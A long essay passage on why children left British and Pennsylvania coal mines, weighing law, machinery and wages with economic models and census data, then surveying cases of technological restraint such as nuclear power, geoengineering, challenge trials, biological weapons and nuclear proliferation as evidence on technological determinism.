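Removing the youngest trappers may have made the northern pits safer. In Northumberland and Durham, interrupted ventilation caused 24 per cent of explosions in the seven years before the ban and 12 per cent in the seven years after it. In Lancashire and Cheshire, where ventilation was simpler and the law weaker, the figure stayed at about 18 per cent. The number of explosions was small and other things may have changed too, but Kirby thinks the ban on boys under ten probably contributed significantly to the improvement in the north.

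The main substitutes for children in moving coal were rails, wheeled tubs, ponies and eventually engines that pulled lines of tubs on a moving rope. Kirby cites an estimate that British pits had 11,000 ponies in 1851, 25,000 in 1881 and 70,000 in 1911. Ponies needed higher underground roads than small children did, and they needed drivers. In Durham in 1894, boys under sixteen still made up about 8 per cent of underground workers and 72 per cent of the drivers. For several decades, then, teenage boys with better equipment usually took over the work of boys of eight. Historians disagree about how much the law contributed to the change.

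Miners also continued to work thin seams after the Act. Fred Boughton, born in 1897, worked as a boy in the Forest of Dean, where he crawled on his hands and toes, pulling a box of coal through passages sometimes only three and a half feet high. Miners in Somerset were still wearing a similar harness in the late 1920s, when a government committee investigated it. The work remained miserable, but people much older than eight could evidently do it.

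Some small pits closed as railways brought in cheaper coal from elsewhere. Nobody knows how many closed for lack of their youngest workers, partly because small, primitive collieries were the least likely to keep records. There is no sign of a loss in national output. Britain produced about 65 million tons of coal in 1854, when official figures begin, and 287 million in 1913, two years after Parliament raised the minimum age to fourteen.

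## Whether law, machinery or wages ended child labour in mines

The coal industry could clearly do without young children, but the reason they left is harder to establish. Between 1842 and 1911 Parliament repeatedly raised the minimum age, owners bought ponies and engines, and most working families became better off. If better haulage would have removed the children anyway, the mines are poor evidence that people can choose how to use a technology.

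### When the children left

Kirby reproduces Charles Booth's census figures for England and Wales, which include the percentage of male workers who were under fifteen:

| | 1851 | 1861 | 1871 | 1881 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 12.6 | 12.1 | 9.7 | 5.9 |
| All occupations | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The share of miners under fifteen hardly changed in the 1850s, then halved over the next twenty years. It fell faster than the share of under-fifteens in other work, so something particular to mining was probably involved. But the timing fits several explanations. Parliament tightened the mining law in 1860 and 1872. The Education Acts of the 1870s drew more children into school. Engines that hauled tubs underground had been spreading since about the 1850s.

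The ages at which miners started work are better evidence for the law. The historian Roy Church estimates, in figures Kirby also reproduces, that the average age of recruitment was 9.0 in the 1830s and 11.2 in both the 1840s and the 1850s. Machinery spread gradually, so it should have raised the age gradually. A jump of about two years in the decade of the Act, followed by no change in the next, looks more like the effect of a legal limit. Some of the jump may come from misreported ages, though, because a family with a nine-year-old boy underground had a new reason to say he was ten.

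Censuses also missed many working children. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) matched the records of two cotton firms to the 1851 census and found that the census left out about a third of the children who worked in factories. If every census missed the same proportion of young miners, the decline would still be real. But Kirby cites the historian Edward Higgs, who thought that later censuses became worse at recording children's work. If so, the figures exaggerate the decline.

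### Kirby's case for machinery

Kirby concludes that children left the mines mainly because their labour was becoming less useful. In the Tyne collieries, the share of underground workers employed away from the coal face fell from 60.5 per cent in 1828 to 53 per cent in 1844. Children and teenagers moved the coal, and most of the fall came from moving it more efficiently.

The decline also seems to have begun before the Act. The historian P. E. H. Hair found that children's share of the workforce fell in the first four decades of the century, and that it fell most in the coalfields with the best equipment. Even Tremenheere, whose job was to enforce the Act, wrote in 1858 that more scientific methods were making very young boys "far less necessary underground".

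Kirby calls the Act "permissive legislation", meaning that it worked only where it suited somebody powerful. It suited the large owners of the north-east, who feared that a sleeping trapper would cause an explosion. By one count, explosions blamed on a trapper's negligence killed 63 people in the north-east between 1836 and 1843, and three in the next seven years.

But Kirby's own evidence suggests that the law helped these owners turn away young boys, which they couldn't easily do alone. The manager of South Hetton complained that when trade was brisk, parents threatened to leave if he refused their small sons. At such times another pit would gladly hire the whole family, so an owner who turned away boys of eight could lose their fathers too. Once the Act applied to every pit, a father had much less to gain by moving. The north-eastern owners were in roughly the position of Firth and Holroyd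 in the version of their problem where each would give up child labour if he could count on the other to do the same.

### Nardinelli, Humphries and the mills

The economist Clark Nardinelli had already made a similar argument about textile mills in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980). He thought new machinery reduced employers' demand for children, while rising incomes made parents less willing to send them. He wrote that the Factory Acts "did not cause the long-term decline in child labor" (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2023).

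Nardinelli's main evidence was that children's share of factory work was falling before Parliament seriously restricted it. A survey of 143 water mills in 1788 counted about two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery as children. In 1835, before the Factory Act of 1833 had taken full effect, another survey found that 43 per cent of mill workers were under eighteen. The surveys may not have defined children in the same way, but the difference is large enough to show that the Act did not start the decline. The Act could still have sped it up.

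Jane Humphries, in *Cliometrics, child labor, and the industrial revolution* (2000), questioned whether Nardinelli's model suited the early industrial economy. The model explains child labour by the sensible decisions of individual families. Humphries doubted that this realistically explained how small children came to work in such appalling places, and wanted historians to use economic theory critically instead of letting it replace their judgement.

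Humphries and Nardinelli also disagree about what happened. According to You and Tertzakian, Humphries used working-class autobiographies and found that child labour intensified during the central period of the Industrial Revolution, when the average starting age fell below ten. Nardinelli relied on parliamentary inquiries. Both could be partly right, since children's share of mill work might have fallen while more children started young in other trades. The autobiographies cover many kinds of work, but the people who wrote them were probably not typical.

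Neither new technology nor the early Factory Acts reduced factory child labour quickly, according to You and Tertzakian. Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire, for example, installed power looms in 1836 and the latest self-acting spinning machines in 1838, but continued to employ young children. The two firms they studied were unusually large, so the pattern may have been different at smaller mills.

Kirby cites Humphries's article on the 1842 Act for the view that it was "sex-specific protective legislation", because it excluded women of every age but only the youngest boys. Women's employment is therefore a useful test of whether the law had any force, since better haulage is unlikely to have made a strong woman of thirty useless while owners still wanted a boy of ten.

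Some employers still wanted women. An overlooker told the diarist Arthur Munby that the ban was "the worst thing that could be for both masters & workers" and that he could hardly get the work done, even at high wages. One coal owner in Huddersfield went on employing girls dressed as boys, and a court convicted him after a constable saw them come out with the coal. So in some districts the law removed workers whose labour was still valuable. It was probably less effective at keeping out under-age boys, whose ages were hard to prove.

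### How a ban can make itself unnecessary

Law and wages may also work together. Basu and Van (1998), in *The Economics of Child Labor*, built a model in which low wages cause child labour and child labour keeps wages low. It has two main assumptions:

- **The luxury axiom.** A family sends its children out to work only if its income from other sources is very low.
- **The substitution axiom.** Adults can do the work that children do.

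Suppose that 100 families live in an isolated valley, each with one adult and one child. The adults always work. A child does half as much work as an adult, for half the wage. A family needs 10 shillings a week, and if the adult earns at least that, the child stays at home. The adult wage falls as more labour is offered, and equals 22 − L/10 shillings a week, where L is the total labour on offer, counted in adults.

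If no children work, L is 100 and adults earn 12 shillings. This is more than 10, so no parent wants to send a child to work. If all the children work, L is 150 and adults earn only 7. Every family then needs its child's 3½ shillings, which brings its income to 10½. The valley can stay in either situation indefinitely.

If one family in the low-wage situation keeps its child at home, wages hardly change and the family has to live on about 7 shillings. But if more than 60 families did so, fewer than 40 children would be working, the adult wage would rise above 10 shillings, and the remaining parents would withdraw their children too.

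More generally, let w(L) be the adult wage when the labour supply is L, N the number of families, γ the share of an adult's work that a child can do, and m the income at which a family stops sending its child to work. Both situations are possible when w(N) ≥ m > w(N + γN).

Now suppose the authorities ban child labour throughout the valley. The adult wage rises from 7 shillings to 12, and each family's income from 10½ to 12. The authorities could then repeal the ban and no parent would send a child back to work. Basu and Van call such a ban a benign intervention, because once wages have risen it no longer constrains anybody.

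The ban cuts the employers' combined profit from 1,125 shillings a week to 500, if the wage equals what the last worker adds to output, as the model assumes. Employers therefore have good reason to oppose a ban that helps every working family.

A ban can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In a poorer valley where the wage is 12 − L/25, adults earn 6 shillings if the children work and 8 if they don't. A family with a working child earns 9 shillings in total, so the ban leaves it one shilling worse off. Parents would still want to send their children to work, so the ban would have to stay in force.

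Banning child labour in only some workplaces may achieve nothing. In the original valley, adults supply 100 of the 150 units of labour when everybody works. If the ban covers no more than two-thirds of employers, those employers can hire only adults while the children move to the rest. Something like this may have happened in Britain. Kirby cites an 1842 newspaper report that excluding children under nine from textile mills had led many parents in textile districts to send very young children down the mines.

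Basu and Van suggest that only the low-wage outcome may have been possible in Britain in the early nineteenth century, both outcomes in the middle of the century, and only the high-wage outcome by 1900. If so, a ban on child labour would have been harmful or very hard to enforce at first, useful by mid-century and unnecessary by 1900. They did not test this idea.

Swinnerton and Rogers (1999), in their comment on the model, *The Economics of Child Labor*, showed that the model's result also depends on who receives the profits. If the valley's families shared the 1,125 shillings of profit equally, each would have an extra 11¼ shillings a week and none would need to send its child to work. So when both outcomes are possible, the valley produces enough to do without child labour, and families send their children to work because so few of them share in the profits.

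### How well the model fits the pits

Some good evidence supports the luxury axiom. Basu and Van cite Claudia Goldin's study of families in late nineteenth-century Philadelphia, where a child was more likely to work if the father was unemployed or earned less. They also point out that, even in very poor countries, families who are not poor seldom send their children to work.

British colliers fit the model less well. Kirby notes that miners earned more than farm labourers throughout the nineteenth century. Yet in the Commission's evidence, boys in west Yorkshire started in the mines at an average age of 8.6, while boys in farming started at 9.1. The South Hetton parents pressed hardest for their sons to work when trade was good, the opposite of what the model predicts.

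Custom was part of the reason. In Lancashire, south Wales and Scotland, colliers often shared out a limited amount of work, and a man who brought a child was allowed to produce more. A Lancashire collier's allowance was called a kale. According to a surveyor from Bolton, a child of six to ten entitled his father to an extra eighth of a kale, and a boy of fourteen to an extra half. The surveyor once saw a child standing idle beside his father, there only so that the father could claim the extra allowance.

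A child like this did not replace an adult or do work that better machinery could take over. If the pit's total output was fixed, the family gained only at its neighbours' expense. Suppose eight colliers in a pit have equal shares of the output. If one brings a small child, his share rises, but if all eight do, the shares are equal again and no family gains from having a child underground. A rule against bringing children would have cost these families very little.

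The substitution axiom fits better, as long as the substitutes include older boys as well as grown men.

It is less clear that the Act ever became unnecessary in the way the model describes. In 1846, three years after it took effect, families in the north-east complained if a neighbour's son started under age, so the law was evidently still restraining them. Parliament never repealed the age limits, so nobody can know when parents would have stopped sending nine-year-olds down the pits without a legal minimum.

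Machinery may also have helped bring about the laws. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (Zilibotti and Doepke, 2005) presents a model in which workers support a ban because children compete with them for jobs, unless their own children bring in a large part of the family's income. If new technology makes skill more valuable, parents choose to have fewer children, depend less on their children's earnings and become readier to support a ban. The model might explain why colliers, who often relied on their sons' work, were slow to support one. Where machinery helped create support for a law, it makes little sense to ask which of the two ended child labour.

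### Pennsylvania's breaker boys

American coal companies also employed children above ground. Anthracite, the hard coal of eastern Pennsylvania, came out of the mine mixed with slate and other rock. Companies crushed it in tall buildings called breakers and sent it down long chutes. Boys sat on planks across the chutes and picked out the slate with their bare hands as the coal slid past. In 1906 the writer John Spargo described trying this for half an hour beside a boy of twelve, who did it ten hours a day for sixty cents.

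Work in the breaker did not require small bodies. Many miners who started there as boys went back when they were too old or too badly injured to work underground, which led to the miners' saying that a man was twice a boy. Companies used boys because their wages were low and because mining families often needed the money.

Pennsylvania banned boys under twelve from the breakers in 1885 and raised the limit to fourteen in 1903. At first, parents could easily evade the limits by swearing that a boy was older than he was. Many thousands of boys still worked in the breakers in the early 1900s, but most had gone by about 1920.

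Machines had taken over much of their work. In a jig, pulses of water lifted the coal while the heavier slate sank. A spiral separator was a chute shaped like a corkscrew. The coal slid down it faster than the slate and flew over the outer edge, while the slate stayed near the middle.

Miners of metal ores had used the principle of the jig for centuries to separate ore from waste, so a lack of invention cannot alone explain why coal companies kept boys for so long. The machines cost money and did not always separate the coal well, and owners had little reason to buy them when boys were paid sixty cents a day. Stricter age limits made boys scarcer and the machines a better investment. It is hard to say how much of the change was due to the law without knowing when and why each company installed its machines.

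Regulation was easier in anthracite mining because nearly all American anthracite came from one corner of Pennsylvania, so a state law covered almost every producer. These producers still competed with other fuels, but no neighbouring state could take over the anthracite trade by allowing younger boys to work. Cotton mills could move much more easily. Whaples reports that 24 states had minimum ages for factory work by 1900, generally around fourteen in the north-east, while most of the South had none.

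Congress tried to deal with this problem in 1916 by banning interstate trade in the products of factories that employed children under fourteen and mines that employed children under sixteen. The Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four on 3 June 1918, according to NCpedia's *Child Labor*. Lasting national limits came only with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938, from which NCpedia dates effective reform. History.com's *Child Labor* says the Act in effect banned children under sixteen from manufacturing and mining. The Act came too late to explain why boys stopped working in the breakers, since most had left almost twenty years earlier.

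### What state age limits achieved

The economist Carolyn Moehling (1999) tried to measure the effect of state age limits for factory work between 1880 and 1910. Child labour was falling even in states without such limits, so simply comparing its level before and after a law would be misleading. She therefore compared children just below the age limit with slightly older ones, in states with and without a limit, before and after the law. This method is called difference-in-differences-in-differences.

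Suppose, using invented figures, that a state sets a minimum working age of fourteen. The share of thirteen-year-olds who work then falls by 8 percentage points, and the share of fourteen-year-olds, whom the law still allows to work, falls by 6. In states without a law, the shares fall by 7 and 6 points. The fall is therefore 2 points larger for thirteen-year-olds than for fourteen-year-olds in the state with the law, and 1 point larger in states without one, so the estimated effect of the law is a reduction of 1 point. Moehling's real estimates were also small, and she concluded that the age limits contributed little to the long-run decline in child labour.

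By contrast, *Regulating Child Labor* (Russo and Feigenbaum, 2020) found that child labour laws and compulsory schooling had large effects, which were greatest in big cities and among the children of immigrants. Russo and Feigenbaum used complete census records from 1880 to 1930, whereas earlier researchers had relied on samples, which might include very few working thirteen-year-olds from any one state. They also covered two more decades, when states may have enforced their laws better, so Moehling could be right about the early age limits even if later laws did much more.

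Moehling's estimate concerns limits on manufacturing, so it is not directly about breaker boys. It is still a good reason not to assume that a law worked just because child labour fell after it passed.

### Children who still mine coal

Some children still mine coal. The US Department of Labor's 2024 list of goods made with child or forced labour includes coal produced with child labour in Afghanistan, Colombia, Mongolia and Pakistan, among other countries. In Meghalaya, in north-east India, miners dig thin seams through "rat holes", tunnels too low to stand in, and campaigners have reported children working there. An Indian environmental court banned this kind of mining in 2014, but illegal pits kept operating. A flood in one of them killed at least fifteen miners in December 2018.

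Engineers have known for generations how to mine coal without children, so the existence of better technology is not enough to end the practice. A machine that pays for itself in Australia may not do so in a small pit where labour costs a few dollars a day. A law is not enough either if nobody inspects the pits and families have no other way to get by.

### Which determinism the coal case refutes

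The British mines refute hard determinism about the use of young children, whatever the main cause of the decline. By 1842 some owners had already barred boys under ten, and some pits with very thin seams employed few of them. The industry also did not need coal-cutting machines to stop employing young children. Kirby notes that men still cut about 99 per cent of British coal by hand in 1900.

A determinist could reply that haulage was the technology that mattered, because hauling coal by hand led to child labour, ponies and engines ended it, and each method left pits only one workable way to operate. This argument fails for children under ten, because pits with similar equipment differed in whether they employed them. It is stronger for boys of ten to twelve, because many pits probably could not have replaced them in 1842.

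The case fits soft determinism well, because thin seams and poor haulage made young children much more useful to owners, and better haulage made it much cheaper to do without them. It does not test the claim that technology develops by its own logic, since nobody in the debate was trying to stop the invention of better haulage.

The evidence supports giving law a substantial part of the credit, but not all of it. The ban on women removed workers whom some employers still wanted. For boys under ten, the Act probably brought forward a change that had already begun, especially in the north-east, where it stopped families from playing one owner off against another. For older boys, machinery and rising wages probably mattered more, and Parliament mostly raised the age limit once many pits could manage without them. If machinery had caused nearly all of the change, people could still have mined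 coal with or without young children, but Parliament would deserve little credit, and the best way to help the children of 1842 might have been to make ponies and rails cheaper.

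## Technologies that were possible but delayed or forgone, and what such cases prove

The coal case cannot show whether people can refuse a useful technology altogether. Answering that question requires cases of technological restraint, in which people decided to delay, limit or forgo a technology they could have developed or deployed.

Some of these cases are much better evidence against determinism than others. Even a convinced determinist would expect people to do without a technology that hardly anyone wanted, or one whose job something else did nearly as well. A delay is also weaker evidence than abandonment, because few determinists claim to know when a technology will arrive.

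### A list of 160 candidates

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected possible cases from many periods, about 160 by his count. He said that many of them needed much more analysis. He described some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

A few of these technologies were late. People had been weaving for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle, a device that carries the thread across the loom, appeared in 1733. That delay was hardly restraint, because nobody had decided to do without the shuttle. Mechanised sawmills are a closer case of restraint. English investors ignored them for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

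Governments considered other technologies and then dropped them. Edward Teller, a physicist who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, planned a ten-gigaton weapon, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network.

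Maas admits that it can be hard to tell why people held back. Some governments thought that a technology would not work or would cost too much, and in other cases rival officials blocked one another. He finds real concern about risks, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. His list is a good source of examples, but not all 160 are cases in which people turned down something they badly wanted.

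AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, took a narrower approach in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. It looked for "resisted technological temptations", where somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back for ethical reasons or because of possible harm to others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, has studied nuclear power, geoengineering and a fast but controversial way of testing vaccines.

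### Nuclear power

France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, so the technology works. Other countries have turned it down, as AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) describes. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in 2011, a few months after the Fukushima accident. Germany closed its last reactors on 15 April 2023, according to MIT's *Inside Germany's power struggle over nuclear energy* (2023).

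The United States made nuclear power very expensive without ever banning it. Regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Utilities have begun hardly any reactors since.

AI Impacts estimated what the United States lost as a result. The estimate assumes that under different rules nuclear electricity would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal, and would replace coal for a fifth of the American supply, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. Americans would then save $16 billion a year, about 4 per cent of what they spend on electricity. Cleaner air would also prevent up to 20,000 deaths a year.

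These figures are probably too high. AI Impacts expects almost no direct saving compared with natural gas, which has already replaced much of America's coal. The assumed cost also depends on American builders nearly matching South Korea's construction costs, which are about a quarter of American costs.

The German estimates are firmer because the plants actually closed. Closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused about 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The reductions in nuclear waste and accident risk were worth about $0.2 billion a year.

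An electricity company would have received only a small part of the value in either country. Most of it would have gone to people who breathe the air, and no company can charge them for that benefit. The project's summary, AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, treats this uncertainty about who stood to gain as the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

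Every country that refused nuclear power also had substitutes, mainly coal and gas. Germany seems to have abandoned it, but Italy may only have delayed it, because Coda Story reports that Giorgia Meloni's government now wants to revive the industry.

Restraint can also make a technology worse. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make something as they make more of it, and nuclear plants were getting cheaper in this way until about 1970. Once countries built fewer of them, engineers had fewer chances to learn. Nuclear power is uncompetitive in many places today, perhaps partly because countries restricted it.

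### Geoengineering

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. A companion study, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

No single government or company would receive close to the full benefit. AI Impacts thinks a large country might gain about $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the global benefit. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for the same price or less. An oil company would gain little and might lose customers if people objected.

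Scientists did much to hold geoengineering back. Until 2006 publishing about it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than fifty papers a year. Outdoor experiments have been harder to carry out. In 2021, for example, a Harvard team called off a test flight of its balloon in northern Sweden after environmental groups and representatives of the Sami people objected.

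This resistance partly sustains itself, because governments are reluctant to try geoengineering without better evidence that it is safe, and opponents block the experiments that would provide that evidence.

Some people doubt that solar geoengineering was ever very tempting. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies, and questions whether even research is wise. *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?* (Kaufman 2025) reports that more than forty experts called geoengineering extremely unlikely to work and likely to be dangerous, although other scientists are becoming more interested. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree, so the basic effect is real, but it is much less certain that governments could produce it safely for decades.

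The restraint is also incomplete. In April 2022 the startup Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. The quantity was far too small to affect the climate, but the company needed no one's agreement to release it.

Cutting emissions is a substitute for geoengineering, though a slower and more expensive one. Most of the estimated benefit of geoengineering is decades away, so a government loses little by waiting. So far the technology has only been delayed, and nobody can yet tell whether it will be forgone.

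### Vaccine trials that infect volunteers

In the last stage of an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they infect volunteers on purpose, so they need far fewer people and can finish in about two months. Researchers have used the method for dozens of diseases, including malaria and cholera. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a campaign group found 38,000 people willing to volunteer, but no one tested a COVID vaccine in a challenge trial until regulators had approved several on the basis of ordinary trials.

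AI Impacts (2023) estimates that these trials could have produced a vaccine two months sooner. If the pandemic had been two months shorter, the United States would have avoided $0.8–1.8 trillion in costs and about 100,000 deaths. A second method, which compares deaths in the first and second years of the pandemic, gives about 20,000 American deaths avoided. AI Impacts considers both death figures too low. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports another estimate, that the trials would have saved one to eight months and 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life.

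The two-month estimate assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020. But AI Impacts says elsewhere in the study that preparation takes at least eight months, and scientists did not publish the virus's genetic sequence until January 2020. Some of the delay was therefore probably unavoidable, whatever anyone thought about the ethics.

AI Impacts thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars in extra profit by launching a vaccine two months earlier, though it is less sure in its summary, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. But the companies needed permission from an ethics board. Such boards have good reason to be cautious, because a volunteer's death in a trial they approved would cause a scandal, while hardly anyone would blame them for rejecting a trial that would have saved thousands of people.

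This arrangement worked as a common rule for drug companies. Ordinary trials were also a fairly good substitute for challenge trials, since those for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines took only about four months. The caution may have done society great harm, but it caused a delay, and researchers still use challenge trials.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. The weapons had worked in trials over the Pacific during the 1960s, when American aircraft released germs upwind of barges carrying monkeys and infected many of the animals.

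Even so, the United States had less to gain from these weapons than their power suggests. They acted slowly and depended on the weather, so generals found it hard to plan their use. They were also cheap enough for poor countries to copy, and the United States, which had thousands of nuclear weapons, had little interest in encouraging that. Its nuclear weapons were an adequate alternative for deterring an attack.

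The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

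The Soviet case supports determinism, since a great power wanted a weapon, promised not to build it and built it anyway. But the United States kept to its decision while its main rival cheated for about twenty years, and it did not become noticeably weaker as a result. This counts against the claim that competition always forces a state to match its rivals. However, American leaders did not know the scale of the Soviet programme and might have behaved differently if they had.

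### The spread of nuclear weapons

The invention of the atomic bomb is one of the best examples for technological determinism. The United States built the bomb in about three years, largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first, and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. The later spread of nuclear weapons is much harder for a determinist to explain.

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that between fifteen and twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces this warning to a secret study by Robert McNamara, the defence secretary. McNamara estimated how soon various countries could test a bomb and how much they wanted one:

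| Country | Years to a first test, as of 1963 | Motivation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | High | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | Very low | Built none |
| Israel | 2–3 | Moderate to high | Has weapons but does not admit it |
| Sweden | 2–3 | Unclear | Gave up its programme |
| West Germany | 4–5 | Moderate | Built none |
| India | 4–5 | Low, but depends on China | Tested a device in 1974 |
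| Italy | 5–6 | Low | Built none |
| Japan | 5–6 | Very low, but depends on China | Built none |
| Egypt | Over 10 | Moderate to high | Built none |

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states. Four of them (the United States, Russia, Britain and France) already had the bomb in 1963. The other five (China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea) have acquired it in the more than sixty years since.

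McNamara named eight countries that might acquire the bomb by 1973. China, Israel, India and South Africa eventually did, while Sweden, West Germany, Japan and Australia did not. He also missed Pakistan and North Korea, which both later acquired it.

Kennedy said in 1963 what might happen, and McNamara knew that Canada and Japan had little desire for a bomb, so it would be unfair to treat the 1963 figures as a simple prediction that failed. The warning also encouraged the United States to prevent what it described. The Kennedy administration pursued a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and Lavoy says that the spread slowed because Lyndon Johnson's government made preventing it a priority. So the wide spread of nuclear weapons was not inevitable, though it was reasonable to fear. Some officials still thought it was inevitable. An American intelligence estimate of 1982 described the future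 spread of the weapons as more a matter of when than if.

Several of the countries that chose not to build nuclear weapons had a strong incentive to build them. West Germany faced a Soviet army on its border, and Japan was close to a nuclear-armed China. But the United States had promised to defend both countries, which gave them a substitute for weapons of their own. Sweden had no such treaty, although its leaders may have expected American help in a war.

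South Africa built six nuclear bombs, then ended its programme in 1989 and dismantled them. This shows that a country can give up nuclear weapons it already has, but none of the other nine countries that have built them has given them all up. (Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet weapons they had inherited.) By contrast, Maas reports that countries abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. It seems to be much easier to stop before getting the bomb than afterwards.

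The world did not give up nuclear weapons. These cases refute the idea that every state able to build them will do so, but not the idea that somebody will. Japan and Germany have refrained for two generations, though both could still decide to build them.

### Human cloning

Scottish scientists produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by the same basic method in 2018. There is no credible report that anyone has cloned a person, which many countries forbid.

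Human cloning is the counterexample that Barnett and colleagues accept, but a fairly weak one. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts, and few doctors would want to take such risks with a human pregnancy. The gains are also small, since most infertile couples have other ways to become parents, such as IVF or adoption. Nobody can yet say whether people have abandoned human cloning or only delayed it. AI Impacts lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case of restraint but has not investigated it.

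### Would the abandoned technologies have worked?

Critics of Maas's list suspect that some of its technologies failed for ordinary technical reasons. In the early 1900s, electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States, and Maas attributes their decline to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel thought poor batteries were a far more likely cause, noting that the energy batteries store for their size or weight rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone.

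The battery explanation is probably the better one, but the two are hard to separate. Petrol cars appealed to people who wanted to tour partly because of their longer range. If more customers had wanted a car just for short trips in town, manufacturers would have had more reason to keep improving electric cars.

Other entries are open to the same doubt. Project Excalibur, an American scheme to shoot down missiles with X-ray lasers, never produced a working weapon. Aircraft designers gave up on nuclear-powered bombers partly because the crew's shielding was so heavy. A determinist can easily explain why people did without technologies that worked badly.

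Maas warns against the opposite mistake of assuming in hindsight that an abandoned technology was never viable, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it had a chance. If people reason this way in every case, nothing can refute determinism, because they will treat every adopted technology as irresistible and dismiss every refused one as useless.

One way to tell whether a delayed or forgone technology was possible is to check whether anyone else made it work, as France did with nuclear power and the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Where nobody did, historians need documents from the time that show what the people in charge believed.

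Such documents are often missing. A weapon that a country decides against may be recorded only in government files, not in museums or war memoirs. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, notes that neither Nixon nor Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, mentioned the decision to give up biological weapons in his memoirs. Parts of the American intelligence estimate of June 1963 on the spread of nuclear weapons stayed secret for decades. The Black Vault's *Cold War Nuclear Assessment Re-Released with Fewer Redactions After Five-Year Review* reports that the government released more of it after a review that ended in March 2026. Scholars add to the problem by paying much more attention to the rise of technologies than to their fall, according to the collection of studies *Technologies in Decline*.

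Maas concludes that his survey may well be an undercount. He is probably right, but the forgotten proposals must include a great many that would never have worked. Finding them all would lengthen the list of candidates but would not necessarily show that restraint was more common.

### Societies that seem not to count

Even when a technology clearly worked, a determinist can dismiss a society that did without it as a counterexample. For example, they could say that Tokugawa Japan, which restricted guns, was not a truly technological civilisation and so has no bearing on modern states.

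Maas, who blogs as criticalmaas, compares this to the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, in which someone claims that no Scotsman takes sugar on his porridge, meets one who does, and replies that he is no true Scotsman. To avoid the fallacy, the determinist needs to define a technological civilisation without reference to whether a society adopted the technology in question. Maas considers five definitions and finds problems with all of them.

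Many people recognise a civilisation by its monuments, roads and armies, which makes it true by definition that all civilisations developed the technologies needed for them. Judging by great art that has lasted favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushan people built a wooden tower at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning repeatedly set it on fire and eventually nothing remained. Judging by how well a society treated its people would exclude many inventive but brutal empires. Judging by survival against rivals brings back survivorship bias.

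The most serious of the five definitions counts only the societies that helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. This definition at least concerns technology, but historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. The history of mining matters most if cheap coal was decisive, but quite different societies become relevant if the cause was printing or a widespread habit of trying to improve things.

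criticalmaas therefore recommends including awkward societies first and deciding afterwards how much weight to give them. He accepts that recent societies similar to our own are usually a better guide. Older ones have an advantage too, because where inventions arrived slowly, historians can more easily separate the effects of one from the effects of the next.

This rule is sensible, but it won't make every example good evidence. Tokugawa Japan was protected by the sea, so it should count for little in an argument about states that face strong rivals every day.

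### How far a case should change anyone's mind

One real case of restraint refutes the claim that people never refuse a tempting technology, but it is only weak evidence against the claim that they rarely do, which is what most careful determinists believe.

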